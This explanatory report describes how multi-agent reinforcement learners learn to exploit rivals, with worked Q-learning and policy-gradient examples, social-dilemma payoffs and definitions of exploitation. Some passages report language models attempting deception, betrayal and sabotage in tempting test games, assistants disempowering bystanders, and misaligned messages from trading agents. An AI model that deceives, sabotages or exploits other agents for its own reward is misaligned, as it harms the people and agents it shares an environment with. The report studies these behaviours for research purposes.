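# How Reward-Maximising Reinforcement Learners Come to Exploit Other Agents

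## Reward learning in a world with other learners

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such systems learn at the same time in a shared environment, so each system's actions change how much reward the others can get.

Suppose two foragers share a fruit patch, and each scores a point for every fruit it picks and nothing for anything else. Early on, both act more or less at random, and the first happens to shove the second, which wanders off for a while. For the next minute the first forager picks all the fruit instead of half of it. Its learning rule credits part of that gain to the shove, so it becomes slightly more likely to shove again. After enough repetitions it routinely drives the other away, although nobody assigned a reward to aggression.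 *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes simulated apple-gatherers that learn much the same behaviour.

The subject has become practical because developers now also train language models with reward, and the agents they build on those models increasingly interact with one another. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) lists large language models, robotics, finance and cybersecurity among the recent applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

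### Agents, rewards and returns

An agent is a system that acts, and its environment is everything it acts on. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and the calculation of its reward are part of its environment, and the second forager is part of the first forager's environment.

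At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it may be anything from a lookup table to a long computation. Many policies involve chance. For example, in a given state the forager might pick fruit with 90% probability and wander otherwise.

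What the agent learns to maximise is the return, its total reward over time. Later reward usually counts for less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ at 0.9, the tenth reward in the sequence counts for about 0.39 of its full value, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for about 0.91. At γ = 0, an agent considers only the reward of the present step. A forager with that setting would never learn to shove, because the shove brings no reward in the step in which it happens and the fruit comes later.

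The reward also defines success, whether or not it matches what the designer intended. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

### Two ways of learning from reward

Most of the experiments on this subject use one of two families of learning method. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The estimate stands for the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

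Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the best next action. The step size α (alpha) sets what fraction of the way it moves.

A small calculation shows how shoving acquires value. Every estimate starts at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The forager happens to be alone and picks a fruit, so its estimate for "pick when alone" rises from 0 to 0.5. Later the rival returns, the forager shoves it, and the rival leaves. The reward is 0, but the forager is now in a state whose best action has an estimate of 0.5. Its estimate for "shove when the rival is here" therefore becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. Shoving has never been rewarded,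 but its estimate is positive because it leads to a state with a valuable action.

To discover such things, the agent has to try actions that do not yet look good. The usual method is to take a random action with some small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. For a single agent in a world with fixed rules, the estimates provably converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink suitably. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the estimates instead, and the method is called a deep Q-network, or DQN.

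Policy-gradient methods can do without value estimates and adjust the policy itself. The policy has a set of adjustable numbers θ (theta), often the weights of a neural network, that determine the probability π(a | s, θ) of each action in each state. In the simplest such method, REINFORCE, the agent plays through a whole episode and then, for every action it took, makes the change

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

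where G is the return that followed the action. The last term is the direction in which θ must move to make that action more probable. It also contains a division by the action's current probability, without which frequent actions would win out simply by coming up more often. High returns thus strengthen the actions that preceded them more than low returns do.

In practice the agent usually subtracts a baseline from G, such as the return it normally gets from that state. Suppose the forager usually ends a day with 10 fruit, but ends a day with a shove with 14. The surplus of 4 makes everything it did that day somewhat more likely, including the shove and some useless wandering. Over many days the effect on wandering averages out, because wandering comes before bad returns as often as good ones, while the shove keeps getting more likely because it tends to come before good ones. Learning this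 way is noisy, which can make REINFORCE slow, but it has an advantage in games. A policy gradient can settle on a definite mixture of actions, such as bluffing at poker a certain fraction of the time, which a learner that always picks its highest estimate has no natural way to do.

### Several learners in one world

The standard single-agent model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the agent's action. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this picture solipsistic, since any second agent can appear in it only as a fixed part of the scenery. Littman's replacement came from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had described it in 1953. A Markov game consists of

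- a set of states;
- for each agent, a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for the present state and the actions of all the agents together;
- for each agent, a reward function of its own, which also depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
- a discount factor.

At the fruit patch, the state records where the two foragers and the fruit are. The actions of both foragers determine whether the first one gets the nearest fruit and where each stands a moment later. In many versions of the model, each agent sees only part of the state.

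The simplest way to learn in a Markov game is to treat the other agents as part of the environment. An independent learner does this by running an ordinary single-agent method on its own experience and reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, trace the idea to Ming Tan, who adapted Q-learning in this way in 1993. Independent learners can use either value-based or policy-gradient methods. The experiments in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) used both DQN, which is value-based, and PPO, a popular policy-gradient method.

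There is a sound argument for the shortcut when the other agents' policies never change. The first forager can then average over what the second tends to do, which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem with fixed odds. Suppose the second forager flees from a shove 80% of the time. The first can treat this as a fact about the patch, where shoving leads to an empty patch with probability 0.8. A policy that earns the most against the others' given policies is a best response to them, and single-agent methods are well suited to finding one.

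Suppose the second forager also learns. It discovers that standing its ground earns more reward, and comes to flee only 20% of the time. The first forager's estimate, learned against a timid rival, is now wrong because the same action in the same state has different consequences. As the first forager adjusts, it changes the second forager's environment in turn. This is called non-stationarity, and it violates the assumption behind the single-agent convergence proofs. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, independent learners may fail to converge except in some special settings, although they often perform acceptably in practice.

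Yorulmaz and colleagues later studied a fairly undemanding kind of stability, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a pattern of joint play that no agent could improve on for itself by committing in advance to some other policy. Under a standard conjecture about the hardness of computing equilibria, they proved that no algorithm can reach such a pattern to high accuracy in polynomial time when the players learn independently. They also gave a slower algorithm that does reach one. So even where independent learners can reach a stable arrangement, there is no general guarantee that they do so quickly, and a stable arrangement is not necessarily good for everybody.

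Researchers use independent learners anyway, because the method needs no communication or central controller and so scales to many agents. It also fits the many real situations in which no party can observe another's internal workings. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses it for simulated foragers as a form of bounded rationality. The agents do not reason about one another's learning, which appears only as a slow drift in each agent's own experience.

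Self-play instead trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and no one has to write a skilled opponent by hand. The agent's environment still keeps changing, but its own progress drives the change. An agent that has trained only with its own copies has learned only how they behave, and Du and colleagues list cooperation with unfamiliar agents among the field's open challenges.

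### Opposed and mixed motives

The potential for conflict depends on the rewards. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Littman designed a learning method for two-player games of this kind. It is not surprising that a chess program harms its opponent's prospects, because it has no other way to win.

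Mixed-motive games, also known as general-sum games, fall between pure cooperation and pure competition. Du and colleagues illustrate them with football. Players who all want their team to win have a common interest. If each player also earns a bonus for every goal they score, their motives become mixed, since a player may now shoot when a pass would have been better, though scoring still helps the team. If the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player's private interest directly conflicts with the team's.

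That last case is a social dilemma, which game theorists study with a small table. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 4, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

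1. R > P: both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.
2. R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at defecting on each other. Here 6 exceeds 4.
4. T > R or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

The fourth condition contains the two motives, greed and fear. Greed is present when T exceeds R, so a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Fear is present when P exceeds S, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses the two words only for these payoff differences, not for feelings, and this is the only sense in which they can apply to a simple learning program.

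The game in the table is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it has both motives. Two other classic games have one each, as the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give for them show:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) | In a single round, defecting pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | always |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | if the other cooperates more than half the time |
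| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | if the other cooperates less than half the time |

The last column comes from averaging the payoffs. If the other player cooperates with probability q, then in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, so defecting is better by one point whatever q is. In Stag Hunt, where the motive to defect is fear, cooperating earns 4q and defecting earns 2q + 1, so a player who expects cooperation with probability above one half has no reason to defect. In Chicken, where the motive is greed, the two expressions are swapped, and the same expectation makes defecting the better choice.

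The conditions also rule out zero-sum games. If the payoffs in every cell of a symmetrical table like this one add up to zero, then R and P are both zero, and the first condition fails because mutual cooperation is no better for the players than mutual defection.

A forager makes hundreds of small moves, none of which amounts to "defect" on its own, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They match a cooperative policy and a defecting one against each other and against themselves, and enter the long-run returns in the table as T, R, P and S. If those four numbers meet the conditions, they call the Markov game a sequential social dilemma. Because a forager can be aggressive to any degree, they measure its aggression and set two cut-offs. A policy below the lower cut-off counts as cooperating, one above the higher cut-off counts as defecting, and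 one in between counts as neither.

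## What counts as exploiting another agent

Exploitation, roughly, is gaining at somebody else's expense. To state this for a Markov game, let Vᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) be the return that agent i can expect when it follows policy πᵢ and agent j follows πⱼ, and let Vⱼ(πᵢ, πⱼ) be what j can expect from the same pair. On a bare test, i exploits j if i could have followed some other policy b for which

Vᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) > Vᵢ(b, πⱼ) and Vⱼ(πᵢ, πⱼ) < Vⱼ(b, πⱼ)

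That is, i's actual policy brings i more, and j less, than b would have brought them, with j's policy held fixed.

The forager that shoves its rival off the fruit patch meets this test, but so does a forager that just eats the last apple. It gets 1 and the other gets 0, but if it had left the apple, the other would have eaten it and the rewards would have been reversed. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a bigger problem for the test. Each player gets 1, but if i had cooperated, i would have got 0 and j would have got 4. The same holds with the players swapped, so by this test each exploits the other.

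The test is too broad because b can be any policy, even one that lets the other agent take everything, and because it ignores how the gain comes about. One could narrow it by restricting the means of gain, fixing the baseline, or requiring deception or coercion.

### Gaining through another's loss of power

Shoving differs from eating in that it reduces what the other forager can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, offer a way to measure such a reduction. They study an AI assistant that helps one user in a space that the user shares with a bystander. The bystander's empowerment is the mutual information between its next few actions and the state it ends up in, or how much its choice of actions reveals about where it will be. If it chooses evenly among four moves that lead to four different places, its empowerment is 2 bits. If something freezes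 it, all four moves lead to the same place and its empowerment is 0. With J for the discounted sum of this quantity over an episode, the bystander's loss is

D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the learned assistant)

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. Yang and colleagues used a randomly acting assistant as the reference. They trained assistants in small grids with movable boxes and rewarded them only for helping the user. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and on how the researchers defined help. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps and whose reward depended on the user's inferred goal. The user gains here, but the assistant's own reward rises with the user's success.

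The measure does not require knowing what the bystander wants, which helps when many agents with unknown goals share a space. On its own, though, it would also count eating the last apple as exploitation, since that removes the other forager's power to get it. Exploitation depends on whether the agent gains through the other's loss. Shoving a rival brings the first forager nothing unless the rival moves, whereas an apple is worth just as much to the eater if the other forager finds another one.

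Some exploitation does not reduce the victim's options. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the word to an agent that uses private information to benefit itself while leaving others, or the group, worse off. In its test case, a supplier bargains with a purchaser who knows less but can still accept or refuse any price, so exploitation cannot require a loss of power. Judging whether an agent has lost power also requires a baseline. In one of Yang and colleagues' layouts, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box there. This disempowers the bystander compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes move the box, but not compared with an assistant that does nothing.

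### Worse off than what?

One natural baseline is the other agent's absence. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, defined taking advantage as bettering oneself through worsening the situation of others. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains that I worsen your situation if you end up worse off than you would have been without me, and I better mine if I end up better off than I would have been without you. Somebody who dumps waste in a river harms the neighbour downstream but takes no advantage, because the dumping would be just as convenient if the neighbour did not exist. A farmer who cultivates land that someone else wanted also harms that person only incidentally. Somebody who seizes the farmer's crop does take advantage, because without the farmer there would be no crop. Eating the last apple is like cultivating the land, because the eater would have eaten it even if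 the other agent had been absent.

This baseline is too permissive. Torek points out that a neighbour whom the farmer has pushed onto poorer land could take part of the crop without violating Gauthier's rule, because she would only be restoring what she would have had without the farmer. By the same reasoning, a forager that shoves its rival away and gets all the fruit does not exploit it, because the forager would have had all the fruit alone. Applying the absence baseline only to the victim's loss does not help either, because taking the last apple then counts as exploitation again.

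Another baseline is cooperation. By that standard, defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is exploitation, since the defector gains one point and the cooperator loses three. To avoid counting mutual defection as exploitation too, the baseline should be reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not. A reciprocator defects against a constant defector after the first round, so an agent that does the same matches the baseline.

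It is harder to say how much a cooperator owes. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he might have been, but it would be odd to say that Batman harmed him. Under the paper's definition, an event harms somebody only if it causes an outcome that is worse than some alternative and below a default level of utility. Batman does no harm if the default is no clubs, but he does if Robin is his caddy and has received clubs every season, because the default then includes the clubs. Similarly, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States but perhaps not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard it as an advantage that people can express their disagreements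 in terms of defaults.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead measure harm against a default action or policy, which is closer to b above. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who takes the default action by following the guidelines may still harm a patient with a rare allergy. This objection is weaker for exploitation, which concerns a policy's expected outcomes rather than one unlucky outcome.

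Many philosophers prefer a fair share as the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one. Half the fruit each is an obvious fair share for two identical foragers, but fairness is hard to define in other cases. If it means splitting the gains from trade equally, a hiker who values survival at $1 million receives 99.9% of the gains and is exploiting the seller.

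None of these baselines suits every case, so a claim of exploitation is incomplete until it names the one it uses.

### Deception and coercion

Requiring that the exploiter deceive or coerce the other agent would exclude the last-apple case without any argument about baselines. It would also fit many of the clearest cases, since harmful exploitation among people usually involves fraud or coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But it could miss the supplier with private information, who need not lie, and a forager that blocks the only path to the fruit without threatening anyone. Pressure also comes in degrees. Few people would object if a seller profited from a customer who forgot to bring lunch and will pay more for a sandwich, but many would object to charging a drowning person $100,000 for rescue.

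Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, treat these kinds of conduct separately. Their system builds text games that tempt language models to misbehave. They define deception as sustaining a false belief over several turns, betrayal as breaking a cooperative arrangement for advantage, and sabotage as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to reach its goal. They use "exploitation" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the use of loopholes. Five current models attempted deception in 55% of the episodes designed to elicit it, betrayal in 50%, sabotage in 43% and the use of loopholes in 30%. Because the episodes were designed to tempt the models, these rates don't measure how often they misbehave in ordinary use. The results also suggest that deception is best seen as one of several means of exploiting another agent.

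### A definition with three conditions

Agent i exploits agent j, relative to a stated baseline policy b, if

1. i gains: Vᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) > Vᵢ(b, πⱼ);
2. j loses: Vⱼ(πᵢ, πⱼ) < Vⱼ(b, πⱼ);
3. the gain comes through j: it would disappear if i's conduct had no effect on j, or if j had not made or done the thing that i makes use of.

The condition on means covers shoving a rival, which works only if the rival moves, and stealing a crop, which exists only because another agent grew it. It also covers sending a false signal that leads another agent away from food, but it doesn't cover taking the last apple.

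### Conduct that looks similar

Two foragers who race for the same fruit are competing, and if the faster one uses only its speed, its gain does not come through the slower one. *What counts as defection?*, an essay on a closely related idea, defines defection as a change of strategy that raises a player's own payoff but lowers the weighted total of the group. Taking another player's apple merely transfers it, so an equally weighted total stays the same and the taking is not defection. The essay also proves that no player can defect from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Defection is therefore a poor substitute for exploitation, because an exploiter and its victim may well have settled into an equilibrium, and the exploiter's steady taking would then not count.

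Crowding spreads small losses over everybody. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues study resources that regrow more slowly as agents deplete them. Suppose picking an apple now prevents three from growing later, and twelve foragers would have shared those three equally. The picker gains 1 apple and loses 0.25, while the other eleven lose 2.75 between them. The total loss is large, but the picker would gain just as much if the others lost nothing.

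Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* describes a free rider as someone who does not pay for goods that she consumes and that are in some sense public. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes a simulated world called Cleanup, where apples grow only as agents clear pollution from a river. An agent that eats apples but never cleans is using the others' work. It exploits them when its behaviour is compared with doing its share, but compared with its being absent, the others lose only the apples it eats.

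Agents in Cleanup can also fire a beam that fines its target, and may use it on free riders. Such retaliation is a response to the target's behaviour and ends when that behaviour changes. If reciprocity is the baseline, withdrawing cooperation in this way is not exploitation, although extortion uses similar conditional penalties to keep one agent's payoff above the other's.

Spite can arise when designers reward an agent for being ahead. If i's reward is its own fruit minus j's, giving up one fruit to destroy three of j's raises i's reward by 2. An exploiter harms another agent to get something else, whereas a spiteful agent is rewarded for the harm itself. In collusion, two agents cooperate to exploit a third, as sellers do in a price cartel. The three conditions still apply, with the pair's joint return in place of Vᵢ.

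Game theorists use "exploitability" for something different again. *MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on policies that people can read as decision trees, gives a formula that for two agents becomes

exploitability of πᵢ = max over π′ⱼ of Vⱼ(πᵢ, π′ⱼ) − Vⱼ(πᵢ, πⱼ)

The exploitability of agent i's policy is how much more the other agent could earn by switching to a best response. A policy can be exploitable even if no one is taking advantage of it, and taking advantage of it doesn't necessarily hurt i. In Stag Hunt, against a player who always cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 4. The cooperator's exploitability is therefore 1 if its partner currently defects, but a partner that switches to cooperating to earn the extra point also raises the cooperator's payoff from 0 to 4.

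### Three hard cases

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor, and one waits until the other backs off. With the payoffs for Chicken, the robot that waits gets 4 and the one that yields gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both edged aside. Compared with both edging aside, the waiting robot gains and the other loses, and the gain comes entirely from the other's retreat, so this is exploitation. But if a building rule gives the waiting robot right of way, the baseline is that it waits and the other yields, so the same behaviour is not exploitation.

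It is harder to say whether an agent is being exploited when it leaves food for a rival. In biology, tolerated theft means letting others take food because defending it isn't worthwhile. Garbus and Pollack found similar behaviour among four simulated foragers. Eating one kind of food earned 0.1 per step and eating two kinds together earned 1, so foragers learned to trade around a campfire at night. In one of five training runs, a forager dropped some of its greens for a second forager before trading with a third. When the researchers took control of the giver and withheld the food, the second forager moved into the trading squares and got in the way. The behaviour appeared again in 3 of 10 later runs in which the food patches were unequal. Losing half a unit of food reduces the giver's reward by about 0.5, while completing an exchange adds about 4.5, so the giver gains more than it loses.

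The second forager exploits the first, relative to a policy of neither taking food nor blocking trades. The first does better by giving up food than by refusing, but only because the second would otherwise block a trade. By contrast, if a forager leaves out surplus food that it could never have eaten, whoever picks it up exploits nobody, since the giver loses nothing.

In chess, competent play within the rules is a more useful baseline than a weaker move, because it is what both players agreed to face. If the baseline is a weaker move, a winning move meets all three conditions and counts as exploitation, though one could call it harmless. If the baseline is competent play, tampering with the clock is exploitation but a strong move is not. Gu and colleagues build a similar safeguard into their games by telling players the norms at the start, so that misconduct can be told apart from ordinary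 competent play.

### Intention, wrongness and habit

Most philosophers use "exploitation" as a term of criticism, meaning that somebody takes unfair advantage of another. Ordinary usage seems similar. Ferguson, in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, reports that people across the political spectrum understand it as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, instead defines exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and treats why this is typically wrong as a separate question.

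The case for also requiring a state of mind comes partly from an example by Jon Elster. The economist John Roemer had defined a group as exploited, roughly, if it would do better by withdrawing from society with its share of the assets and the rest would then do worse. In response, Elster imagined puritans who work hard only because they can look down on an idle group nearby, whose members idle only because the puritans' way of life repels them. The idlers would be better off apart and the puritans worse off, yet this hardly looks like exploitation. Ferguson has proposed that an exploiter must gain unfairly and either believe that the gain wrongs the other or be negligent in not believing it.

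A table of Q-values has no such belief, so the shoving forager exploits nobody on Ferguson's account. The three conditions above describe only conduct and its effects, so they apply to even the simplest learner and imply no blame. But they cannot exclude Elster's puritans, who could have hidden their way of life from the idlers and would have produced less if they had.

A strategy is any rule for acting, whatever produced it, while an exploitative habit is an exploitative policy that past reward has strengthened and that the agent repeats without weighing the harm each time. The word "habit" has some scientific backing. Leibo and colleagues note that researchers regard the family of methods that includes Q-learning as a candidate theory of how animals learn habits. The forager's estimate for shoving is based on what followed earlier shoves. If shoving stopped leading to fruit, the estimate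 would fall only as the agent shoved again and found nothing, whereas a planner that recalculated the consequences could stop as soon as it learned of the change.

### Measuring it

The simplest measure is a count of hostile acts. For their Gathering game, Leibo and colleagues divided the number of times an agent fired its beam by the time both agents were in play. Such counts are easy to compute, but they include shots that miss and leave out less obvious tactics such as standing in the way. Gu and colleagues therefore score whether a model attempted a behaviour, whether it carried it out, and whether it succeeded.

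Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for a whole group. N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is agent i's undiscounted total reward. The last two columns compare invented 100-step episodes in which two foragers collect fruit at a steady rate.

| Measure | Formula (averaged over episodes) | Each picks 10 | One picks 18; the other picks 2 and is out of play for 50 steps |
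|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σᵢ Rᵢ / T | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equality | 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sustainability | (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the average step at which i collects reward | about 50 | about 50 |
| Peace | (NT − total steps agents spend out of play) / T | 2 | 1.5 |

Efficiency is the same in both episodes. Equality differs between them, but its minimum depends on the number of agents. That minimum is 1/N, reached when one agent takes everything, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve.

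The measures can also move in opposite directions. In Perolat and colleagues' apple-harvesting game, agents first learned to harvest so fast that the apples stopped growing back, and efficiency fell to less than half its starting level. They then learned to knock one another out of play for 25 steps at a time. Peace declined, but with fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples recovered and efficiency rose slightly above its starting level. A researcher who tracked only the total harvest during this second phase would have seen an improvement and missed the growing conflict.

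Group measures do not identify who exploited whom. To identify this, researchers have to replace one agent's policy with the baseline, rerun the game against the same opponents, and compare both agents' returns. *What counts as defection?* suggests something close to this for Gathering, with not firing the beam as the baseline. One more run, in which the beam fires but has no effect on its target, tests how the agent gained. If its extra apples disappear, they depended on the beam's effect on the other agent.

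## When taking from another agent pays, and why the learner ignores the harm

An agent can learn to exploit others without any motive to harm them, because its learning rule compares actions only by their effect on its own return. The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to show this exactly.

### The missing term

Let x be the probability that agent 1 cooperates and y the probability that agent 2 does. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, averaging over the four outcomes gives agent 1

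V₁ = 3xy + 0·x(1 − y) + 4(1 − x)y + 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 3y

and, by symmetry, V₂ = 1 − y + 3x. If agent 1 becomes slightly more cooperative, its own payoff changes by −1 per unit of x, whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's payoff changes by +3 per unit. A policy-gradient learner follows the slope of its own return, so its update contains the −1 and not the +3. It lowers x by 0.1 to gain 0.1, which costs agent 2 0.3. It would make the same change if the cost to agent 2 were 30, or if agent 2 benefited.

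Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, derived this slope for every game with two players and two actions. They proved that when both slopes are constant, as they are here, the players end up at a Nash equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action. Here, that action is defection for both. Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time, which earns each of them 2, and both lower their probability of cooperating by 0.1 per round. Each round, an agent gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.3 from the other's. After five rounds both always defect and earn 1, even though every change benefited the agent that made it.

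The proof assumes that the players know the payoffs and can see each other's probabilities. REINFORCE estimates the same slope from sampled rewards, which adds noise but not the missing term. Even modern actor-critic methods, which combine a policy with value estimates, optimise only each agent's own return, according to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026). The +3 enters the update only if a designer puts it there, for instance by adding the other agent's return to the reward.

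The learner ignores benefits to others in the same way. In Stag Hunt, the slopes with respect to x are 2y − 1 for agent 1 and 2 + 2y for agent 2. If agent 2 cooperates more than half the time, both slopes are positive, so agent 1 learns to cooperate and helps agent 2 as a side effect. When the two slopes have opposite signs, agent 1's learning harms agent 2.

A learner does respond to the part of the harm that falls on itself. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained independent learners in Commons Harvest, a game where apples regrow unless a patch is picked bare. As in the earlier example of crowding, the picker bears only part of the later loss, but that part is larger in a smaller group. Suppose, for illustration, that picking one apple now means 4.5 fewer apples for the group later, with the loss spread evenly. In a group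 of four, the picker gains one apple but later loses about 1.1, so it does better to wait. In a group of five, it loses only 0.9 and does better to pick. Willis and colleagues found a similar threshold. Groups of two to four kept up good harvests in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples and their performance collapsed.

### When driving off a rival pays

In an invented example, a patch yields 0.2 apples per step, which two foragers split equally. One can drive the other away, but this takes five steps, during which the attacker eats nothing. The rival then stays away for 25 steps.

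Ignoring discounting, the attacker gives up 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 apples during the attack and then gains an extra 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, so it ends the 30 steps with 5 apples instead of 3. The rival eats the whole yield during the attack and nothing afterwards, so it ends with 1 apple instead of 3. Relative to peaceful sharing, this meets all three conditions for exploitation.

If the patch instead yields more than both can pick, each picks at its maximum rate of 0.5 apples per step. The attacker gives up 2.5 apples to attack and gains nothing, because it cannot pick any faster alone. The rival loses 12.5 apples, more than in the scarce patch, but a learner has no reason to repeat the attack.

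| Patch | Discount factor γ | Attacker's loss during the attack | Attacker's gain while the rival is away | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | +2.00 |
| Scarce | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.11 | +1.62 |
| Scarce | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| Plentiful | 1 | 2.50 | 0 | −2.50 |

The discount factor matters because the attacker gives up reward first and gains it later. With γ at 0.8, an apple five steps away counts for only a third of its value, and most of the 25 steps of eating alone count for almost nothing. Attacking increases the agent's discounted return only when γ is above about 0.87.

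Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on the attacker's skill. If an attempt takes five steps and succeeds with probability p, then at γ = 0.99 attacking raises the attacker's expected return when 2.11p exceeds 0.49, which means more than about 23% of attempts must succeed. The attacker also needs a way to affect the rival for long enough. Without discounting, keeping the rival away for five steps or fewer would not make up for the five steps spent on the attack.

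An attacker gains less in a larger group because it shares the benefit with everyone who remains. If n foragers share the patch equally, removing one of them for 25 steps gains the attacker more apples than it loses only when n is below six. With twelve foragers, the attacker loses about 0.08 apples and gains about 0.04. Attacks can still produce a net gain in a large group if only a few foragers compete for each patch.

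Leibo and colleagues varied several of these conditions in Gathering, where tagging a rival earns no reward in itself. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes a related harvesting game in which conflict can benefit individuals at first, but too much tagging reduces everyone's output over time. The example assumes a fixed yield, so it omits this later loss.

The evidence on scarcity from agents built on language models is weaker. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message when their inventory was in the lowest quarter for the run. When a core panel of three judges supplied the labels, the ratio fell to 1.10, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The results also do not show whether the agents misstated facts to obtain goods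 or checked them less carefully under pressure.

### How a learner finds the attack

The forager can discover the five-step attack without being shown it. If each step offers eight actions, as in Gathering, random choices produce a particular five-step sequence about once in 33,000 attempts. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million steps, so a sequence this rare can occur many times. The learner also does not have to find the whole sequence at once.

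An agent that accidentally shoves a rival within reach loses one step of eating instead of five. At γ = 0.99, 25 steps of eating alone are worth about 2.2 apples more than 25 steps of sharing, so such a shove increases the agent's expected reward even if it works only about one time in twenty.

Q-learning passes credit back from eating alone to the shove, as in the earlier calculation, and then further back. Once standing within reach of the rival has a high value, so does the step that brings the forager within reach, and then the step before that. For a forager that has learned to hit reliably, the advantages over continuing to share are:

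| Steps left in the attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage in apples (γ = 0.99) | 2.10 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.74 | 1.62 |

The last figure is the net gain of the full attack in the earlier table. An accidental shove has grown, one step at a time, into an approach that looks planned, although the agent never planned it.

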